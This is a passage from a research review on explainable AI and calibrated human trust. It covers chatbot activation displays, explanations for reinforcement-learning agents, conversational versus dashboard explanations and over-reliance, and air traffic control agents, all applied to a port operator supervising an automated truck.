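| After the chat | Starting score | −0.34 | not significant |
| After the chat | Final score | −0.35 | not significant |
| After the chat | Average score | −0.36 | −0.32 |

All the numbers in the table are statistically significant. The benefit on the main outcome came mostly from chats with the role-playing character, which people also found harder to judge without a display.

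The evidence is mixed for Karny and colleagues' claim that this shows better calibration to behavioural drift. By their own account, the final score measures how well people tracked changes from turn to turn, and the dynamic display did not score significantly better than the static one. They had expected this because they asked participants about the conversation as a whole. The experiment is therefore better evidence about overall impressions than about noticing drift. The dynamic display's advantage on the main outcome (*p* = 0.037) also needs to be replicated, preferably in a preregistered study.

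### Scoring people against the display

Both displays show the same kind of score that the experiment counts as correct, so participants who see a display would come closer to that score than participants who have to guess, even if the score is wrong. When participants gave their rating before the chat, the sunburst was next to the form, so Karny and colleagues treat that rating mainly as a comprehension check. They argue that nobody could simply copy the closing rating, because it required combining many turns. Combining them takes some judgement, but participants who average the scores they saw will still tend to agree with the score counted as correct.

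One participant asked the role-playing character about making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. This person ignored the dynamic display and read the replies. They called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The empathy score was below zero at every turn and averaged −0.38, so the rating counted as a very large error. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies seemed supportive on the surface.

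The score may have measured something that wasn't apparent in the text, or its zero may have been in the wrong place, since the new formula also has no step to set it. Independent readers could have rated the conversations to determine which explanation was right. In another case, a participant with the static display found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" after its empathy score had fallen to about −0.5, so the scores do sometimes match what people see.

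A result from the first chat raises the same doubt. After ten minutes of conversation, people's ratings were further from the scores than before, with the error rising from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-playing character. If the scores described visible behaviour well, watching that behaviour should have brought the ratings closer to them.

Ventura and colleagues avoided this problem in their skin-lesion study by comparing people's judgements with the model's measured performance. They also registered their plans in advance and paid a bonus for accurate estimates. The chatbot experiment shows that people can read an activation display and use it in their judgements, as they would have to with a layer display, but it doesn't show that they understood the chatbot's behaviour better.

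### Why the two studies came out differently

The second study seems to contradict the first, in which the sunburst raised people's trust without measurably teaching them anything. The two studies' designs differ in many ways.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 246 |
| Who wrote the system prompt | The participant | The researchers |
| Task | Create a companion | Judge a chatbot's changing personality |
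| Display | Redrawn only for a new system prompt | Static, or redrawn after each message |
| Share of variance explained by prompt level | 34 to 90 per cent | At least 90 per cent |
| Trait ratings | Before the display only | With the display, before and after the chat |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both asked people to rate how well they could predict the chatbot, and no display raised these ratings in either study. The improvement in the second study was in calibration error, which the first did not measure after people had seen the sunburst. The largest effect, −0.49, appeared before the second chat began, when both display groups saw the same kind of unchanging chart as in the first study. Asking people to rate traits while they could see the chart may therefore be enough to explain that part of the improvement.

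The updating probably mattered for the main outcome too. If the two displays reduced errors by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, and the dynamic one was 0.32 better than the static one, the static display was about 0.2 better than none and the dynamic one about 0.5. The studies also differed in sample size. With 80 participants, the first study would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.36, even if it had measured the right thing.

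In the second study, trust in the chatbot rose significantly (by 0.27 points) among people without a display, but not among people with one. Karny and colleagues interpret this, along with a similar pattern in self-rated predictive ability, as a sign that the displays reduce overconfidence. But they don't report a direct comparison of the changes, and a significant rise in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

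Differences between the tasks could explain why a display was associated with higher trust in one study but not the other. In the first study, participants saw a chart of something they had made, and one wrote that they were proud of it. In the second, participants judged other people's chatbots and were told to watch for changes in personality, which may have made them wary. The difference could also plausibly be due to chance, since the first result was weak.

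### From chatbots to trucks

Huang and colleagues conclude from earlier research that lay users generally prefer signals of a model's confidence and context to understanding its internals, because they want to know when to trust it and how to stay in control. Two of Huang's coauthors, Baez and Pataranutaporn, also built both sunburst displays. Participants rated the first sunburst highly, but they had no confidence signal to compare it with, so their ratings don't contradict Huang and colleagues' conclusion.

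Simple signals can mislead too. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random. Trust fell when people checked the citations.

The most useful idea for Mira is to name what the network represents, so that she can compare it with what she sees. A port could record the controller's activations when the left side is blocked and when it is clear, then subtract the clear average from the blocked one. In the toy controller, units A and B in the first layer have activations of 3 and 3 when an obstacle touches the truck on the left, and 3 and 0 when nothing is there, so the direction is (0, 3). The current activations of 3 and 1 score 1 along this direction, compared with 3 for a touching obstacle, so the screen would show "blocked on the left, 33 per cent".

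If the camera showed a pallet on the left and the screen showed 0 per cent, Mira would know, like the man whose chatbot suggested dresses, that the command rested on a mistake. A display that gave each layer 50 per cent of the influence would give her nothing to compare with the camera. But a plain readout of the obstacle sensor would work just as well in this example. Activations tell her more only if the network loses or distorts information from the sensors.

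A trait score also doesn't measure a layer's influence on the output. The sunburst researchers took all their scores from a single layer, chosen because the traits were easiest to read there, and such a layer may have little influence. Before using such a display, the port would have to shift the activations in a copy of the controller, as Chen and colleagues did with their chatbot, and confirm that the steering changes. Huang and colleagues warn that directions of this kind don't always work in conditions unlike those used to find them. For example, a direction found on dry days might fail in heavy rain, when Mira would need it most.

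The tasks differ even more than the displays. None of the chatbot users had to supervise a process, stop a wrong command or meet a deadline of a few seconds. People with the dynamic display said they checked it more often than people with the static one (*d* = 0.68), and they found it less clear (*d* = 0.32). Checking a less clear display more often matters little in a ten-minute chat, but Mira also has a camera picture to watch.

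The dynamic display also highlighted the biggest change after every message, even if it was small. A steering display built the same way would flash at every command, and Mira would soon learn to ignore it. The port would have to use its recorded drives to set a threshold for how big a change must be before the display highlights it.

Karny and colleagues suggest that a later version could help people monitor AI agents during long tasks and decide whether to intervene. Like Mira, those people would be able to stop the system, and researchers could count how often they did so at the right moment.

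## Explaining learned control policies to the people who watch them

A program that plays a video game resembles the port's controller more than a chatbot does, because it has to choose one action after another while the scene changes. Many such programs learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program, called an agent, tries actions and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its network until its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in any situation, earns a lot of reward.

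Mira could read all the agent's code and still have little idea what the agent will do. The code multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code would run a good driver or a bad one, depending on the weights. The programmers choose the reward but not the behaviour. Rewards can also come late, so a move that looks pointless may lead to a reward twenty moves later.

### Choosing which moments to show

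Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three agents to play Pacman, where the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agents had the same network design and amount of training but different rewards. One earned reward for every point it scored, one only for eating power pills (which make the ghosts edible), and one for points, with an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The agents learned different strategies, and the researchers wanted to know how best to show people the differences.

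The study tested two kinds of explanation. The global explanation was a short video of selected moments, meant to describe the agent's behaviour as a whole. The local explanation described a single decision, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find the parts of the screen that mattered most to it and colouring them green.

The agent's network gives each possible action a value, its estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the method that selects the moments, uses these values:

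importance = highest value − second-highest value

Suppose the port's controller values left at 50, straight at 51 and right at 50 on an open stretch of quay, for an importance of 1. Beside a stack of containers, it values them at 10, 52 and 20, for an importance of 32. The second moment would go into the video unless a very similar one was already there.

Each video showed five moments, with ten steps before and after each. The 133 participants formed four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw important moments, and two saw moments picked at random from the agent's play. One group in each pair also saw the green maps.

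In the first task, participants watched each agent, described its strategy and selected up to three objects as most important to that strategy. For the power pill agent, they gained a point for selecting power pills or Pacman and lost one for selecting any other object. In the second task, they watched two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus if they chose the better player. This choice is closer to a measure of reliance than of "appropriate trust", the term Huber and colleagues use, because participants never rated their attitude to the agents.

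| | Random moments | Random, with maps | Important moments | Important, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Chose the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction in the first task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Without maps, showing important moments improved both the object score (*p* = 0.008) and the choice of agent (*p* = 0.014). People who saw random moments did hardly better at choosing agents than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among people who had maps, important moments again improved the object score, but the gain in choosing agents was not significant.

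The maps had no significant benefit in either task. They may have helped people who saw random moments to choose the better agent (*p* = 0.062), but in the same group the object score fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps would raise that score (*p* = 0.965). A test for a fall would have given *p* ≈ 0.035, but it would have been unplanned and one of several. The maps may also have improved the written descriptions. Among people who saw important moments, those with maps scored 2.13 and those without 1.50 (*p* = 0.088), mainly because the maps helped them notice that the agents relied on what was close to Pacman.

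Before a shift, a video of important moments could show Mira how the controller behaves in difficult situations. But the importance scores come from the network's own estimates. If the controller misses a fallen pallet, it may value all its options about equally, and the video would then leave out a moment she needs to see.

### What a relevance map leaves out

LRP passes relevance back through every layer, but the map shows only the scores for the picture. In the small steering network, LRP scored four units in two layers, but a map would show only the 0.48 for the first sensor reading and the 0.02 for the second. Huber's participants learned which parts of the screen had mattered, but not what any layer had done. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how people would use a display of the layers.

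The maps also reflected the network's last two layers too little, a fault that participants couldn't see. Huber and colleagues found it by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, which also showed that the maps did depend on the weights. The last two layers turn what the network has detected into a value for each action, so a map that explains "go left" may look much like one that explains "go right". Sixt and colleagues had found the same weakness in the z⁺ rule, which this version of LRP uses for those layers.

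Many people ignored the maps or misread them. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the green areas. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when its map covered many areas. They assumed that the agent was considering more information, but it had not yet learned which information was important.

Seventeen participants in the second task had taken a course in AI or done research on it. Those who saw important moments chose the better agent an average of 2.5 times out of 3 with maps and 1.6 times without. Each group had only four or five such people, so this result only justifies running a larger test with engineers.

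Saliency maps have not clearly helped people predict what an agent will do next. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match a Pacman agent's maps to the scenes they came from. But Huber and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on predicting agents' actions and reported no clear advantage for people who had maps.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the maps with reward decomposition, which splits the value of an action into one part for each kind of reward. For the truck, going left might be worth 30 for progress and −25 for the risk of a collision. These figures substantially improved people's understanding. Selecting important moments, which had been so useful in Pacman, helped only a little. The paper suggests two reasons why maps had done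 worse. People can see from a map what information an agent used but can't easily tell how it affected the decision, and a map calculated afterwards may not be faithful to how the agent decided. The parts of the reward, by contrast, are values the agent learned in training and uses to choose its actions. The port would have to train its controller with separate rewards to get these values.

Research on still images gives a better idea of when saliency maps help. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of these maps in image classification. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference and sometimes made it worse. The method used to produce the maps had surprisingly little effect on the result.

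The task mattered more. Maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding its biases, usually when the AI was wrong. They helped less often in tasks about the image, such as identifying its contents with the AI's help, and then usually when the AI was right.

An engineer looking for faults in the truck's network has a task about the AI, and a map might well help her. Mira's task is closer to one about the image, because she has to judge from the camera picture what the truck should do. If the pattern holds for her task, a map would help her accept correct commands but seldom help her catch wrong ones. This is uncertain because Müller left out studies that used video.

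### Explaining one decision or the whole policy

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) also compared local and global explanations in *xSRL*, using a task more like steering a truck. An agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attack replaced some of its actions with harmful ones. Some agents had a safety patch that let them act safely despite the attack.

The local explanation consisted of two numbers for a given moment, the expected reward and the risk of breaking a safety rule. The global explanation was a graph, with a box for each group of similar situations and arrows for the actions that led from one to another. The researchers' method, xSRL, added the two numbers to the graph. The 270 participants watched videos of the agents and answered three questions: what an agent would probably do in a risky situation, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the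 goal safely.

| Correct answers | Two numbers | Graph | Graph with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without a patch | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Agents with a patch | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best. But each percentage is based on about 270 answers, so for patched agents the combination beat the plain graph by only ten answers, which could easily be chance. For agents without a patch, it had no advantage. In that row, the graph's lead of 33 answers over the two numbers is less likely to be chance. As in Pacman, people learned more from an overview of the agent's behaviour than from details of single decisions.

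Every group received some explanation, so the study can't show how much any explanation improved on watching the videos alone. That matters because the videos already showed a patched agent succeeding and an unpatched one failing. The graphs were also not very faithful. Their predictions matched the agent's real action 63 per cent of the time when there was no attack, 43 per cent under attack, and only 32 to 34 per cent for agents with safety measures. People answered best about the agents whose actions the graphs predicted worst, which suggests that they learned part of what they knew from the videos.

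### Explaining actions by their consequences

People usually explain an action by what it is meant to achieve. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built explanations of this kind for an agent that plays StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. The researchers drew a graph by hand showing which things in the game affect which others, and through which actions. Software then estimated the strength of each link from the agent's play during training.

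Users could then ask "why" or "why not" about an action. For example, if a user asked why the agent had not built barracks, the explanation was that building a supply depot was more desirable, because more depots would help it destroy more enemy units and buildings. The software found the answer by comparing the current situation with one in which barracks would have been the best choice.

The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. One group saw only the game. Another read which variable an action was likely to increase. The third got brief causal explanations, and the fourth got detailed ones. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for answering "I don't know".

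| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Brief causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The brief causal explanation was significantly better than no explanation (*p* = 0.006) and than the relevant variable (*p* = 0.034). Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and people without an explanation did barely better. People got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right with the brief explanation and 4.2 without any. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation, so the extra detail had no visible benefit.

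People rated their confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it was. None of these four measures of trust differed significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player. If it was a poor player, a good explanation should have left trust low. The experiment included only one agent, so it can't show whether people's trust was calibrated.

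The method would be hard to apply to a truck. Someone has to draw the graph first, and the StarCraft version had only nine variables. The method also works poorly when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. In a computer test, the causal model predicted about 95 per cent of the StarCraft agent's actions but only 57 per cent of a simulated walking robot's.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) removed the need to draw the graph. Their software learns the links from recorded play, though experts still choose the variables. They tested it on MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game, with eight people who had each played such games for more than seven years. Each participant predicted what would happen next, once with a causal graph of the current situation and once with scores for how much each variable had contributed. All eight predictions made with the graph were right,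 compared with four of the eight made with the scores.

The result is encouraging but rests on 16 answers. Even if the graph made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that four people did better with it and none did worse, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. Participants' average trust ratings for the graphs were above 4 out of 5, but they did not rate their trust in the scores. One expert was confused by a loop in which two types of unit each reduced the number of the other until the experimenter explained it, whereas Mira would have only a few seconds and no one to explain the graph to her.

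These two methods have done the most to help people predict an agent, but neither shows what happens in the network's layers. Madumal's graph describes how actions change the game, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their graphs match the agent's behaviour without recovering its neural computations.

### Trust in agents that fail

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) studied agents that seemed more skilful than they were. The agents played Amidar, a game in which the player moves along the lines of a board to collect points while avoiding enemies. They appeared to hide and dodge cleverly, but when the researchers removed a single enemy, an agent played much worse. The agent seems to have used the enemies' positions as a cue for its next move, without any general strategy for avoiding them.

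The explanation combined a chart, a set of "what if" pictures and a written commentary. The pictures showed whether the agent would still do well after a small change, such as an extra line on the board. The chart tracked how wrong the network's estimate of its future reward was during the game. It also tracked how far the current situation was from the nearest one in training, as measured by the activations in the network's second-to-last layer.

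Eighteen participants watched three agents, one group with the explanation and another without it, and then filled in questionnaires.

| | With explanation | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 2.60 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 2.67 | 0.03 |

The increase in trust was not significant, as the paper's results section correctly states, although its abstract calls it significant. The *p*-value of 0.058 comes from a one-sided test for an increase, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.12. When participants predicted how well the agents would do from 36 still pictures, the explanation made little difference.

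Even a clear rise in trust would have been hard to count as an improvement, because these agents failed as soon as the game changed slightly. As in the NeuroViz study, the ratings also mix trust in the display with trust in the network behind it, because some statements were about the agent and others were about the display, such as "I can trust the Automated Game Player UI".

One part of the display, the distance from training, could still be useful at the port because it is available while the truck is moving. The error in the estimated reward is not available until later, because Druce and colleagues had to play each game to the end to calculate it. The distance might rise in heavy rain if the controller had trained mostly on dry days. Before using it, the port would have to check that the controller gives wrong commands more often when the distance is large.

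*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* provides better evidence that an explanation can expose a fault. Without saliency maps, 68 per cent of the students thought that the faulty Breakout agent was watching the ball. With the maps, 68 per cent recognised that it was using the irrelevant green dots. Saliency maps were ideal for exposing this fault because the agent was looking at the wrong thing. They would help much less with a controller that looks at the right container but misjudges its distance.

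Shefin and colleagues also asked people to pick the safer of two agents under attack, when only one agent had a safety patch. On average, 70 per cent chose correctly with the two numbers, 84 per cent with the graph and 81 per cent with both. For one type of patch, only 12 of the 30 people who saw the numbers alone chose correctly, fewer than expected from guessing.

| Explanation | Predicting the agent | Trust ratings | Faulty agents |
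|---|---|---|---|
| Important moments (Huber) | Not tested, but better understanding and choice of agent | None | No |
| LRP maps (Huber) | Not tested, and no significant gain in understanding | None | No |
| Brief causal explanations (Madumal) | Significantly better | No significant change | No |
| Causal graphs (Zhang) | Better, but only 16 answers | High, with nothing to compare | No |
| Chart, "what if" pictures and commentary (Druce) | Little difference | Higher, but not significantly | Yes |
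| Graph with risk and reward (Shefin) | Better than numbers alone, with no unexplained group | None | Yes |

Only Madumal's brief explanations significantly improved prediction compared with no explanation. None of the studies shows convincingly that an explanation raised trust and nothing else, though Druce's comes closest.

Causal explanations have not yet been tested on a faulty agent, and they could do badly. Madumal's method assumes that the agent is trying to do what is best, and looks for a goal that its action would serve. If a truck's controller turned left towards a fallen pallet because it had not detected the pallet, such a method might explain that turning left was the quickest way to the gate, which would give Mira a sensible reason for a dangerous command.

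## Explanations tested with drone security and air traffic control tasks

Like Mira, air traffic controllers often have little time to decide whether an action is safe. They also have accidents to prevent, unlike the people who watched Pacman and StarCraft agents. Researchers have tested explanations with controllers in the UK, Italy and Sweden, and with people who checked warnings about attacks on drones. None of the displays showed the influence of a network's layers, but the tasks resemble Mira's more closely than watching a video game does.

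### A dashboard and a conversation about drone alerts

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, published in August 2026, concerns software that looks for attacks on a drone's wireless link, such as flooding the drone with messages or sending it false ones. The software uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and was right in 81 per cent of test cases. The researchers also tried a small neural network, which was right in only 75 per cent. They chose the trees, so there were no neural network layers to explain.

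The 57 participants formed three groups of 19, and all had experience with AI or machine learning. The paper calls them operators but doesn't report any drone experience. Each participant checked the same 20 alerts after the event. The software's verdict was right for 14 and wrong for six. The researchers mixed high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts so that participants couldn't use the software's confidence to tell which were wrong.

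One group saw only the verdicts. Another had a dashboard with four kinds of explanation:

- a graph of how the probability of an attack generally changes with one measurement
- scores for how much each measurement contributed to this verdict
- the smallest change in the measurements that would have led to a different verdict
- a form for changing a measurement and seeing the new verdict

The third group could get the same information by asking questions in ordinary language. A language model chose the explanation that fit each question, ran it and summarised the result.

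People rated the conversation slightly higher than the dashboard for understanding (3.78 against 3.68), usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). With only 19 people in each group, the 0.03 difference in trust is too small to show that people trusted one more than the other.

Participants answered before and after using the explanations, so the researchers could report RAIR (mistakes corrected after right advice) and RSR (right answers kept despite wrong advice).

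| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the advice | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switched to the advice after disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

These figures have a serious problem. Taken at face value, they mean that both kinds of explanation helped people correct their own mistakes but made them much worse at resisting the software's mistakes, and that the conversation did the most harm.

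### The same figures in an experiment on loans

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Of the five groups, one had no explanation, one had a dashboard, and one had a conversation with a language model. For these three groups, the averages and standard deviations for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR match those in the drone paper to two decimal places. The standard deviations for accuracy also match, but the averages differ for the dashboard and conversation groups.

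Both papers also report the same test statistic for RSR, an H of 38.26. H measures how clearly several groups differ, and is roughly the share of the variation that lies between groups multiplied by one less than the number of people. Calculating H from each paper's averages and standard deviations gives about 10 for the drone experiment, which had 57 people in three groups, and about 38 for the loan experiment, which had 306 people in five groups. The published value therefore fits only the loan experiment.

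The drone paper neither cites the loan experiment nor explains the match, which may come from an innocent mistake in preparing a table. Until there is an explanation, the drone figures shouldn't count as independent evidence about reliance.

The loan experiment is the better source. Each participant judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Because each application had only two possible answers, the published averages are enough to calculate how often people accepted right and wrong advice. In the dashboard group, for example, an average of 8.6 of 10 answers matched the advice and 6.5 were correct, so people must have accepted about 6.05 of the 7 right recommendations and 2.55 of the 3 wrong ones.

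| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 76% | 86% | 87% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 70% | 85% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 63% |

Without explanations, people were slightly more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice. With the dashboard, they accepted nearly all advice, correct or not. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70 per cent, more than any group's average.

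Higher trust did not go with better rejection of wrong advice. People with the dashboard rated the system higher than people without explanations on one part of the trust questionnaire, which asked whether they could understand and predict it. The two groups' ratings of its reliability did not differ significantly. The language model group tended to trust the system a little less than the dashboard group, though not significantly, yet resisted wrong advice least. In a further analysis, people who trusted the system more tended to over-rely on it more.

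He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The language model group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people without explanations, but did worse than the other groups with explanations on a test of which facts about an applicant mattered most to the AI. A simpler conversation with scripted questions was the only version that significantly raised RAIR, from 0.35 to 0.60, but it also lowered RSR from 0.57 to 0.23.

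An interactive layer display could easily have the same effect on Mira. She might spend ten minutes selecting layers, feel she understood the controller, and then accept a command she would have questioned before.

### Two agents that direct air traffic

An air traffic controller is responsible for the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector. She gives pilots instructions, called clearances, such as to climb or turn. In the exercises described below, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

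Project Bluebird is developing software agents that could propose or issue clearances. Its partners are the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the agents, and neither description mentions a neural network. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules taken from expert interviews and training material. Falcon plans a route for every aircraft and keeps adjusting the routes by an evolutionary method, which tries variations and builds on the best ones.

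Instructors from the NATS training college graded both agents on the same three half-hour exercises that human trainees take. After the first round, the developers revised Hawk and had it tested again.

| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
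| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed on safety even though they always kept aircraft far enough apart. The college teaches controllers to give clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions followed. An instruction is therefore a bad one if it leaves one aircraft climbing towards another's path and only a timely second instruction will prevent a collision, even if the aircraft stay apart. Hawk's assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

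Such grades depend on judgement, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors rated each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64, compared with 0.074 for the NeuroViz students. The instructors agreed about as much on the agents' runs as on the trainees' runs.

### What controllers made of the displays

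In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues then asked working controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. When an aircraft was selected, coloured circles marked the other aircraft that limited what it could safely do. For Falcon, lines also showed the planned routes. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to infer what it would do next from a list of its recent clearances.

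The circles helped controllers find mistakes. In one case, Hawk had marked an aircraft called TomJet because a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, they couldn't understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to navigating for itself.

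Controllers found Hawk's behaviour easier to understand than Falcon's, although Hawk showed them less information. Falcon showed them complete plans, which one controller called "a lot to interpret".

Seeing what an agent was doing did not make controllers trust it. They often trusted the agents less because they judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. One controller described becoming more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, much as a lasting fault gradually reduced trust in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant. According to Procter and colleagues, controllers may distrust even a safe and transparent agent if it doesn't meet their professional standards.

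This distrust was probably justified, since college instructors had independently failed both agents on safety. Few studies of explanations include a way to check whether people's trust changed in the right direction. But the findings are preliminary and qualitative. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part or which versions of the agents they saw. There was no comparison group that worked without the circles and plans, and nobody counted the errors the controllers found or missed.

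It also matters whether the circles are faithful. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out how to establish confidence in Project Bluebird's simulator and requires agents to explain their plans with enough accuracy and fidelity. What counts as a relevant aircraft depends on the agent, so each agent needs its own check. Experts can judge whether the circles mark the aircraft they would have picked.

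But expert approval doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. Controllers would approve of a circle around the right aircraft even if that aircraft had no effect on the agent's decision to turn. This is less of a concern with Falcon, because its circles mark the aircraft whose routes it optimised together. A neural network has no such list, so engineers would have to estimate which aircraft influenced its decision, and the estimate could depend on the attribution method they chose.

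### Why Mallard keeps its reasoning in the background

A third agent, Mallard, shows how much a rule-based system can reveal about itself. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes. Every few seconds it goes through these steps:

1. It plans an efficient flight for every aircraft.
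2. It simulates the next hour, with changes in the wind, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact.
3. If two aircraft would come too close, it classifies the conflict (for example, as two aircraft meeting head-on) and tries solutions from a ranked list.
4. It simulates the whole sector again after each attempt, in case the solution has caused a new conflict.
5. It issues clearances from the first complete plan that is safe. If it finds none, it moves the aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a human.

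Mallard can store every step, so its designers propose a detailed display for training and for checking the agent. Controllers could inspect the plan for each aircraft, see what would trigger each instruction, and replay how Mallard classified and solved a conflict. In one example, a controller moves along a timeline to confirm that one aircraft will descend through another's level in about 13 minutes.

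For routine work, Kent and colleagues propose a much simpler screen that would show the planned routes, the clearances ready to issue, and any conflicts, each with a suggested solution. They argue that a controller directing live traffic needs to see what the agent intends to do and whether it is safe, and that the full reasoning would be an unnecessary mental burden. The controller could still ask for the reasoning behind a particular decision.

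The designers have built prototypes of both screens but haven't yet tested them with controllers, so the burden is an assumption. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a European project, ARTIMATION, that offers some support for it. Eleven controllers and ten students resolved simulated conflicts with three displays: the solution alone, a heat map of possible solutions, and an explanation told as a story. The experts doubted that the visual explanations would improve performance and thought more transparency would be most useful in less urgent work, such as planning.

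The port could divide things up in the same way. Before her shift, Mira could replay difficult moments from earlier drives with a detailed display. During the shift, she would see the camera picture and the truck's intended path. The weakness is that she would ask for the controller's reasoning only if something looked wrong, so she would have no cause to ask when it had a bad reason for a sensible-looking command.

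Mallard's record also has an advantage over a layer display because it uses controllers' own terms to log the steps the agent actually took. An engineer can log every activation in a neural network just as exactly, but Mira couldn't tell from that log that the truck had turned to avoid a container.

### How British controllers keep their tools in perspective

Air traffic controllers already work with software that makes mistakes. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) spent time in two British operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators and talked to 12 controllers for about an hour each. Current tools warn controllers when aircraft may come too close. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts flagged by such a tool "were never conflicts". Another thought that 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on" but had learned where to be careful.

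The researchers call this knowledge a tool's trust contours, after the contour lines on a map. A controller may trust a warning about two aircraft at the same height but doubt one about an aircraft that is about to climb. Lee and See would call this trust with high specificity. The tool doesn't have to be perfect as long as the controller knows when it is likely to be wrong.

Controllers learn the contours partly from one another. They work in watches, groups that share a shift pattern, and members of a watch swap tips and discuss why a colleague did something differently. Different watches use the same equipment slightly differently. Mira might take months to discover that the truck misjudges wet containers, but she could learn it in her first week if Tom told her.

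A follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), describes how trust in tools relates to trust in colleagues and in the institution. A controller who knows a colleague well may take shortcuts and leave some agreements unspoken. She is more formal with a newcomer, but she still relies on the training and testing that qualified them for the job. To keep that qualification, British controllers must direct traffic for at least 14 hours a month.

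When controllers doubt a tool, they can draw on:

- their own experience and their colleagues' of unusual cases
- their understanding of how the tool works
- other tools, to see whether the results agree
- their training, which tells them never to base a decision on tools alone

The second item supports teaching Mira something about the network. But controllers already have this understanding when a doubtful case comes up, and they don't need a live picture of how the software is working internally to have it. The last item is a rule that applies even when a controller feels sure of the tool, so traffic safety doesn't depend entirely on well-calibrated trust.

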